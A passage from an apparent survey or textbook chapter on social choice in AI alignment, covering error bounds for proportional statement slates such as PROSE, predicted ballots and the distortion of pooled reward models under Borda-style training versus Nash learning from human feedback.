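Let β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1. Ratings may then fall short by 2, and a group must be 1.25 times as large, so it needs 25 people instead of 20 to claim a 40-word statement. Suppose 25 people would all rate a 40-word statement 5. While all of them remain unmatched, a request for a statement rated at least 5 produces one of up to 40 words with at least 0.8 × 25 = 20 true supporters. Their predicted ratings are at least 4. When the algorithm reaches level 4, it therefore finds a statement with enough supporters for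 its length, and it can't move on to level 3 until it has matched at least one of the 25. That person's predicted rating for her statement is at least 4, so her true rating is at least 3.

The 2β arises in the same way as the 2ε in the plug-in rule's bound, here from underrating the statement the group wants and overrating the one it gets. A writing query adds δ because it can return a statement that its supporters rate δ lower than requested. The group must be 1/γ times as large because the statement may attract only a share γ of the possible supporters. If μ were 0.5, the algorithm would have to request 80 words to be sure of matching the best 40-word statement. An 80-word statement needs 40 supporters, so the group would need 50 members.

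Under the guarantee, some members of a group can still end up with a rating below 3. In the example, it only prevents this from happening to 25 or more people who share a claim. If 60 people would rate the same 40-word statement 5, up to 24 of them may still end up below 3.

The algorithm runs the same way whatever the errors are, so the developer can use it without first estimating them. She had to estimate them to choose q or κ, and she still needs to know them to work out what the slate guarantees.

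### Why the rating bound is exact

No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. Suppose β = 1 and δ = 0, and there are 16 participants and room for eight statements of equal length, so any two people can claim one. Each statement has a group of people who rate it 3, and everyone else rates it 1. The rating query always returns 2, which is within 1 of both ratings, so all statements look equally good for everyone.

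Suppose two of the participants share a view that nobody else holds. A request on behalf of several people produces a statement for these two only if they make up more than half of the group. Otherwise, it produces one for the other members, and the algorithm can't tell which of these happened. Whichever eight statements the algorithm chooses for the slate, at least 28 of the 120 possible pairs would rate all eight 1, although a statement they would rate 3 exists. Their shortfall is 2, or 2β. If δ is positive, the requests can also miss a better statement that the pair would rate δ higher, which makes the shortfall 2β + δ.

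The bound on group size is nearly optimal. For a slate of k statements, no algorithm can guarantee a factor below k/(μ(kγ + 1)). With γ = 0.8, μ = 1 and 20 statements, this lower limit is 1.18, compared with the algorithm's 1.25, and the gap between them shrinks as the slate gets longer.

### The faster version

The algorithm makes many queries. A faster version requests statements only at the current rating level and at the maximum length allowed for each number of supporters. It has the same guarantee as the original if the only error is in the number of supporters (γ).

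With β = 1, the faster version can fail completely. At level 5, the writing query may return a statement that many people rate exactly 5. If the rating query predicts 4 for each of them, the statement has no supporters. The faster version then requests a new statement at level 4, which people may rate exactly 4 and the rating query may predict they rate 3. This can continue down to the lowest level, where everyone counts as a supporter of any statement, so all participants may end up with a statement they rate 1. The full version avoids this because at level 4 it still requests statements that people would rate 5. Errors in length cause a similar problem, because the writing query may return the right statement only when given a length that the faster version never tries.

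Boehmer and colleagues compared the versions in simulations with 60 participants who had random opinions on five issues. A statement could cover any of the issues, and full agreement on all five was worth 12.5. A third version used only statements that covered every issue. Each cell gives the average true utility of participants' matched statements, followed by the number of slates out of 100 that broke the exact requirement:

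| Errors | All issues only | Faster version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.56 / 31 | 4.49 / 0 | 4.49 / 0 |
| β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 | 3.36 / 98 | 3.86 / 65 | 4.26 / 45 |
| β = δ = 2, γ = μ = 0.70 | 2.96 / 99 | 3.15 / 98 | 3.44 / 100 |
| β = δ = 3, γ = μ = 0.55 | 2.79 / 99 | 2.62 / 100 | 2.95 / 100 |

With random errors, the violations were much smaller than the guarantee allows, but the exact requirement soon failed. When the simulation instead used the worst errors allowed, the average utilities in the last row were 0.88 for the faster version and 2.46 for the full one.

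### Tests on written opinions

The practical system, PROSE, uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query. GPT-4o tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably, so PROSE subtracts points when a statement leaves out details of a participant's opinion. To save computation, it tries only 12 or 17 different lengths, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets. Two contained 80 reviews each of a birth control pill, one with an even spread of scores and one with an uneven spread. The third contained 80 reviews of a weight-loss drug, and the fourth contained comments from 41 people on how to improve the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates could have about 160 words. The paper compared PROSE with four other methods:

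- a version that chooses five statements of any length, which made its slates two to three times as long
- sorting the participants into clusters with similar opinions and writing a statement for each cluster
- giving GPT-4o all the opinions and asking for a proportional slate
- giving GPT-4o only the topic

The table shows the mean rating from 1 to 6, followed by the percentage of 100 sampled statements that revealed a violation of the exact requirement:

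| Method | Pill, even | Pill, uneven | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 / 19 | 3.87 / 14 | 3.39 / 10 | 3.54 / 5 |
| Five statements | 3.05 / 31 | 3.11 / 34 | 3.20 / 20 | 2.76 / 22 |
| Clusters | 3.14 / 30 | 3.28 / 23 | 3.02 / 17 | 2.79 / 37 |
| GPT-4o with opinions | 2.76 / 65 | 3.10 / 36 | 2.75 / 39 | 3.06 / 13 |
| GPT-4o with topic only | 2.58 / 68 | 2.77 / 41 | 3.15 / 19 | 2.54 / 32 |

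PROSE had the highest mean rating and the fewest violations on every dataset. Its lead in mean rating was statistically significant except against the version with five statements and GPT-4o with only the topic, both on the weight-loss drug dataset. The sampled statements came from PROSE's own runs, which may favour PROSE because it had already had the chance to add them.

GPT-4o rated these slates in place of the participants, using a different prompt that made it reason step by step. To check both prompts, Boehmer and colleagues used real votes by 51 people in the Bowling Green consultation. For 84% of them, each prompt gave a higher average rating to five comments the person had voted for than to five they had voted against. These averages don't show how wrong a single rating can be, so they provide no estimate of β. The two prompts' results were only weakly correlated across people (0.13),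 but both prompts used the same language model and may share some of its errors.

The slates also look odd to a human reader. The slate for the pill with an even spread of scores has 14 statements. Several are near-copies saying that the pill works well once the side effects subside, and the last is the single word "Disappointing". Boehmer and colleagues explain that the process often picks a short statement for part of a group first, which leaves too few people to justify a longer statement that would have suited the whole group.

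### Predicted ballots

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) predicts a complete ballot for each person. Everyone's reward model is a weighted sum of the same scoring functions, of which there are few, so a developer can add a new person by estimating only that person's weights from a few comparisons. Each model in a jury of these personal models then ranks the candidate replies, and a voting rule picks the winner.

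Freedman's experiment used only simulated jurors. Their weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and respect for authority, followed assumed patterns for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The estimated models ordered 91%, 86% and 90% of pairs of replies correctly for the three centuries. These figures are probably optimistic because the simulated jurors' true preferences had exactly the form that the models assume.

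High ranking accuracy doesn't ensure that the predicted first choice is right, and with ten candidates, plurality has no guarantee if 10% of the predicted first choices are wrong.

The voting rule and the selection of jurors also mattered. Freedman drew 200 random juries of 30 for each of three questions and applied four voting rules. When all the jurors came from the same century, the most frequent winner was the same under every rule for seven of the nine combinations of question and century. With jurors from all three centuries, this was true for only one of the three questions. On a question about marriage, the most frequent winner under instant-runoff voting was chosen by only 41% of these mixed juries.

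### Errors concentrated in a minority

Good average accuracy can hide a group whose opinions the model predicts badly. Suppose 100 people need a joint statement, and the model predicts 90 of them perfectly but assumes that the other ten think like the majority:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| True rating by 90 people | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| True rating by 10 people | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| True average | 4.60 | 4.73 |
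| Predicted rating for everyone | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The rule that maximizes the mean prediction chooses A, although B has the higher true average. Choosing A lowers the average rating by only 0.13, but it lowers the ten people's ratings by 4 points each. A welfare function that considers only the lowest rating would choose B if it had the true ratings. With the predicted ratings, it also chooses A, because the model fails to predict the ten people's dissatisfaction. Both rules choose A even though, for 90% of the people, the model correctly predicts which statement they prefer.

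A proportional slate can fail in the same way. Ten people out of 100 can claim 20 of a slate's 200 words. If the model wrongly predicts that they would rate the majority's statements 5, the algorithm may match them to those statements and never look for one they would like. The largest error β is then 4, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 8 on a scale that spans only 5 points. The majority loses the guarantee too, because β is the largest error for any member. A check that uses the same predictions would not detect the failure.

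Freedman's bound on how far a jury's values can drift from the population's has a different weakness. It depends partly on the average error in the jurors' estimated values, measured as a distance between 0 and 2, and this average can be the same for a few large errors as for many small ones. It is 0.2 if the model gets ten of 100 jurors exactly backwards and the rest exactly right, and also 0.2 if the model is wrong about every juror by an angle of about 11 degrees. In the first case, ten people's predicted ballots are the reverse of their true ones, while in the second most ballots change little.

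Boehmer and colleagues list bias for or against particular viewpoints among the risks of their system. Such bias can come from the training data. For example, Bakker and colleagues excluded from training about a third of their participants, whose repeated ratings were inconsistent. If some groups are more likely to give inconsistent ratings, excluding those participants leaves less training data from these groups. Predictions may also be worse for people who write briefly or leave their reasons unstated, since the predictions are based only on their text.

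The surest way to find such errors is to ask the participants. If 30 of the 100 people rate statement A after the system has chosen it, the chance of missing all ten members of the minority is about 2%. The developer should look at the lowest ratings as well as the average, because a typical sample would contain three ratings of 1 and still average 4.6.

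## One reward model for people who disagree

The systems in the previous section predict each person's opinion separately. Most developers instead pool all their annotators' comparisons and fit a single reward model. If people's utilities differ, the pooled model can rank replies wrongly even with honest annotators and unlimited data.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for a recipe, and it can give either a short version or one with an allergy warning. Their utilities run from 0 to 1:

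| | Short recipe | Recipe with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 85 people without allergies | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 15 people with allergies | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| True average | 0.51 | 0.575 |

Each person chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model with sharpness s = 5. A person without allergies then picks the short recipe 62% of the time, and a person with allergies picks it 0.7% of the time. In the pooled data, the short recipe wins 0.85 × 62% + 0.15 × 0.7% ≈ 53% of comparisons, so the fitted model scores it higher by ln(53/47) ≈ 0.12, or 0.024 in units of utility after we divide by s. But the recipe with the warning has the higher average utility, by 0.065. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of the 53% more precise.

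The error arises because choice probabilities flatten as the utility gap grows. A gap of 0.1 moves the probability 12 percentage points away from one half. A gap ten times as large, 1.0, moves it only 49 points, about four times as far, so strong preferences count for too little. If people chose less consistently, with s = 1, the probability would change almost linearly with the gap, and the recipe with the warning would win 51% of comparisons.

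A cleverer analysis of the same data would not help, because a group of 100 identical people who all slightly preferred the short recipe would also choose it 53% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that unless choice probabilities are linear in the utility gap, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in average utility, even with only two replies. Methods designed for diverse preferences don't necessarily solve the problem either. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that they generally still assume everyone's preferences are equally strong or reliable.

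### The limit for every method

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model with the same s, and that the number of users is unlimited. They consider one question at a time, so the reward model doesn't have to generalize. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

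(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many options. At s = 5 this is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility.

For the proof, suppose there are 100 options, one of which is special. About 2.5% of users value the special option at 1 and the other options at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the other options at 0.01. With s = 5, we can set the size of the minority so that the special option wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other options also tie with one another, so the data are coin tosses and contain no information about which option is special. Any method picks some option at most 1% of the time, and that option could be the special one. The special option has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others 0.0098, so the distortion is about 2.5. It approaches the bound as we add options and reduce the 0.01.

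The bound rises with s because people who choose very consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick her worst option over her best 1% of the time. This gives s ≈ 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The bound also doesn't grow with the number of options, unlike the distortion of voting rules that use only rankings.

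### Borda voting and maximal lotteries

Without a limit on the distance from the baseline, standard reward-model training is equivalent to Borda voting. An option's Borda score is its chance of winning a comparison against a randomly drawn opponent. As we saw with the replies about the jumper, if the model can give each reply any score, the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each reply's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If opponents also come from the same distribution for every reply, a reply's expected share of wins rises with its fitted score, so the fitted scores and Borda scores rank replies in the same order. Training that only maximizes the fitted score then returns the Borda winner.

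A maximal lottery instead compares options directly and may choose among them at random. It is a set of probabilities such that an option drawn from it wins at least half the time, on average, against any other option or lottery. If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that option. Randomness matters when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A:

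| Option | Borda score against the other two | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 25% |
| C | 45% | 25% |

Borda chooses B because B beats C by a large margin, although most users prefer A to B. The lottery ties with each option. Against A, for example, it is equally likely to draw B, which loses by 20 percentage points, and C, which wins by 20.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two replies people prefer, without giving each reply its own score, and then trains the language model against opponents generated from its earlier versions. The aim is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative.

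Gölz and colleagues prove that this achieves the lowest possible distortion. Let k be the amount by which a user's chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 exceeds one half, which is 0.493 at s = 5. The choice curve is steepest where two options are equal, with a slope of s/4, and it rises by k in total as the gap grows from 0 to 1. For any options x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y), these facts give

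(share of users choosing x over y) − ½ ≤ (s/4) × U(x) − k × U(y).

Now let x be a draw from the maximal lottery and y the best option. The lottery wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average, and the best average utility is at most s/(4k) times the lottery's. This ratio equals the lower bound. The proof for Borda has to use the inequality twice, because a Borda winner need only do well against random opponents and not against the best option. The ratio is therefore squared. The next table gives the share of the best average utility that each method guarantees:

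| Sharpness s | Chance of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 92% | between 85% and 90% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 39% | between 16% and 29% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 20% | between 4% and 12% |

The exact guarantee for standard training is unknown. The lower figure in each range comes from the squared bound, and the higher figure comes from examples where Borda does badly.

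If each user makes several comparisons, the general lower bound no longer applies to every method. It still applies to any method that has at most a 1/m chance of choosing an option that loses to every other by majority, where m is the number of options. Both methods in the table meet this condition.

Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't necessarily correct the pooled error. With two recipes, both methods choose the short one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user, who value short, medium and long summaries at (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The medium summary has the lowest average utility, at 1.0 compared with 1.33 for each of the others. With s = 1, however, it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of them, so both methods choose it.

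### Which replies people compare

A reply's Borda score also depends on its opponents. In another example from the same paper, two equally common types of user value three replies as follows, again with s = 1:

| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If the third reply makes up 2% of the replies drawn for comparison and the other two split the rest equally, the fitted model ranks the second reply highest. If the third reply's share rises to 4%, the model ranks the first reply highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens even with unlimited data.

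Paraphrases can have the same effect. Language models often write one answer in many slightly different ways, and extra versions of the third reply would raise its share of the comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers have proved that a weighted form of Bradley–Terry training prevents this by giving less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. The developer must still decide how to measure how similar two replies are.

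Shirali and colleagues also found this sensitivity in survey data. They used answers from 5,101 Americans to a Pew question about whether they would consider an electric vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated utilities for three political groups, and the average utility was highest for the last option, but Borda ranked the third option first. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an opponent changed the Borda winner. Because the utilities came from a model of how people choose, the result shows that the two rules can disagree on realistic data, but it doesn't show which answer was best.

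### With a limit on distance from the baseline

Developers usually also limit the KL divergence from the baseline. This can make standard training much worse, because the reply with the highest score may be out of reach and the reward model may have ranked the remaining replies wrongly. Suppose s = 10 and users value three replies as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 users in 2,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
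| 1 user in 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |

A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often (5.5 times in 10,000, compared with 3.7 for A) because B has one enthusiastic supporter. If C makes up 99.98% of the replies drawn for comparison, A and B are hardly ever compared with each other, and the fitted model scores B above A, even though A would win 73% of direct comparisons with B.

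Without a KL limit this does no harm, because training chooses C. But suppose the baseline produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. A modest limit then allows any mix of A and B but keeps the probability of C negligible. Standard training moves almost all the probability to B, whose average utility is one two-hundredth of A's. Nash learning compares only policies within the limit, so it chooses A.

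Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with s in cases like this. The same is true of DPO, which is equivalent to standard training in their setting. Nash learning keeps its earlier guarantee for every baseline and every KL limit, relative to the best policy within the limit. The proof also works for other convex limits, including one on the chi-squared divergence.

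The example is extreme, since almost all the comparisons involve a reply that the baseline practically never gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly standard training can do when the compared replies come from the baseline. They prove that the distortion of standard training can be unlimited at any s if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

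### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far, the fitted model could give each reply any score. In practice, it computes scores from a reply's features, which can cause a further error. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of these features. They prove that the fitted model can score reply A below reply B even when every user prefers A.

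Their construction has three pairs of near-copies. Suppose two-thirds of users give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and the rest give them weights of −1 and 0. Everyone compares every pair of replies and always picks the one she prefers:

| Reply | Features | Utility to two-thirds of users | Utility to the rest | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0, 1.00 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
| A2 | 1.9, 1.00 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
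| B1 | 1.0, 1.00 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.51 |
| B2 | 0.9, 1.00 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C1 | 0.0, 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| C2 | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Every user prefers C2 to C1, but the fitted model scores C2 lower because C2 has less of the first feature. The best-fitting weights are about 0.42 for that feature and 0.09 for the second. These weights depend mainly on comparisons between the A, B and C groups, where the features differ a lot. C1 and C2 have almost the same features, so ranking them wrongly reduces the model's accuracy only a little.

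Without the linear restriction, the fit would follow the Borda ranking, which always respects unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that, with the restriction, the fit can violate unanimous preferences under every convex loss function in a broad family, including the usual one for Bradley–Terry models. It can also overturn a consistent majority. In the table, two-thirds of users agree on the order of all six replies, and a linear reward with weights of 1 and 4 would reproduce that order, but the fitted model does not.

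The loss of utility is small here because C2 is only 0.1 better than C1. Real reward models also learn their features during training, whereas the theorem takes them as fixed. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case and cite a later result that extends the failure to richer types of model.

### Rules for linear rewards

One remedy is to penalize the model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that this method reproduces a consistent majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always preserve unanimous preferences, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

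Their own rule adds unanimity as a requirement:

1. Count how many other replies each reply beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
2. Consider only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the reply with the highest Copeland score that can be first in such a ranking. Fill the second place in the same way, and continue to the last.

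In the table, this rule produces the order that two-thirds of users want, with C2 above C1. Linear programming can check each step quickly. Applying the rule requires knowing which option the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous, and a developer could only estimate these from samples. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and do not claim that it outperforms current training.

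The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the recipe example, it would choose the short version because 85% of people prefer it. Requirements such as unanimity rule out some bad rankings, but they don't ensure high average utility.

### More than one score

Several proposals avoid giving each reply a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores to keep disagreement visible. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of reward models, fitted so that the share of models scoring one reply above another matches the share of people who prefer it. For the two recipes, 53% of the models would score the short version higher. The set preserves the disagreement, but it reproduces how often people choose a reply rather than how much they value it.

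Using more than one policy can also raise average utility. A single recipe for everyone achieves at most 0.575. If the assistant asked about allergies first, it could give each person the version that is better for them, for an average of 0.66. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that methods for diverse preferences have not yet reached widely available models, and that there is a limit to how pluralistic a single model can be. It adds that comparisons omit a person's reasons and whether she is answering for herself or for the public good, as well as the strength of her preference.

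### Asking each person for more

A natural response to the lower bound is to collect more than one comparison from each user. With many, a developer could fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person and average the scores. As we saw, the constant missing from each person's scores doesn't affect which reply has the highest average.

Even two comparisons per person can help. In the example with 100 options, suppose each user compares one option with two others and makes independent errors. The special option wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, and any other option 25.0%. This difference identifies the special option, but a developer would need nearly 40,000 users per option to detect it 80% of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite more general results in which two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three replies, reveal the whole distribution of preferences under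 certain assumptions about its structure.

To use this information, the developer must record which answers came from the same person and choose a method that uses that record. Borda voting and maximal lotteries discard it. Shirali and colleagues prove that average utility can't be learned from anonymous comparisons, and propose a correction to DPO that uses pairs of answers from the same user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that datasets often lack annotators' identities.

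Choices alone still cannot separate sharpness from the scale of utility. A user with a utility gap of 0.1 and a sharpness of 50 makes the same choices as one with a gap of 1.0 and a sharpness of 5. A developer who wrongly assumes that everyone has the same sharpness will give too much weight to careful annotators. Response times might help distinguish sharpness from scale, since people may take longer over close choices.

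Direct ratings avoid the flattening of choice probabilities. If people rate the two recipes from 0 to 1 and their errors average out, the mean ratings approach 0.51 and 0.575, even with one anonymous rating per person. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 330 ratings of each recipe would detect the difference 80% of the time.

But people use rating scales differently. Suppose the people with allergies avoid the ends of the scale and rate the short recipe 0.25 and the one with the warning 0.75, instead of 0 and 1. Their preference for the warning then adds 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 to the difference in mean ratings. The majority's preference for the short recipe subtracts 0.085, so the short recipe wins again. Ratings are therefore most useful when the developer can tie the scale to outcomes that mean much the same to everyone, such as whether a reply made someone ill.
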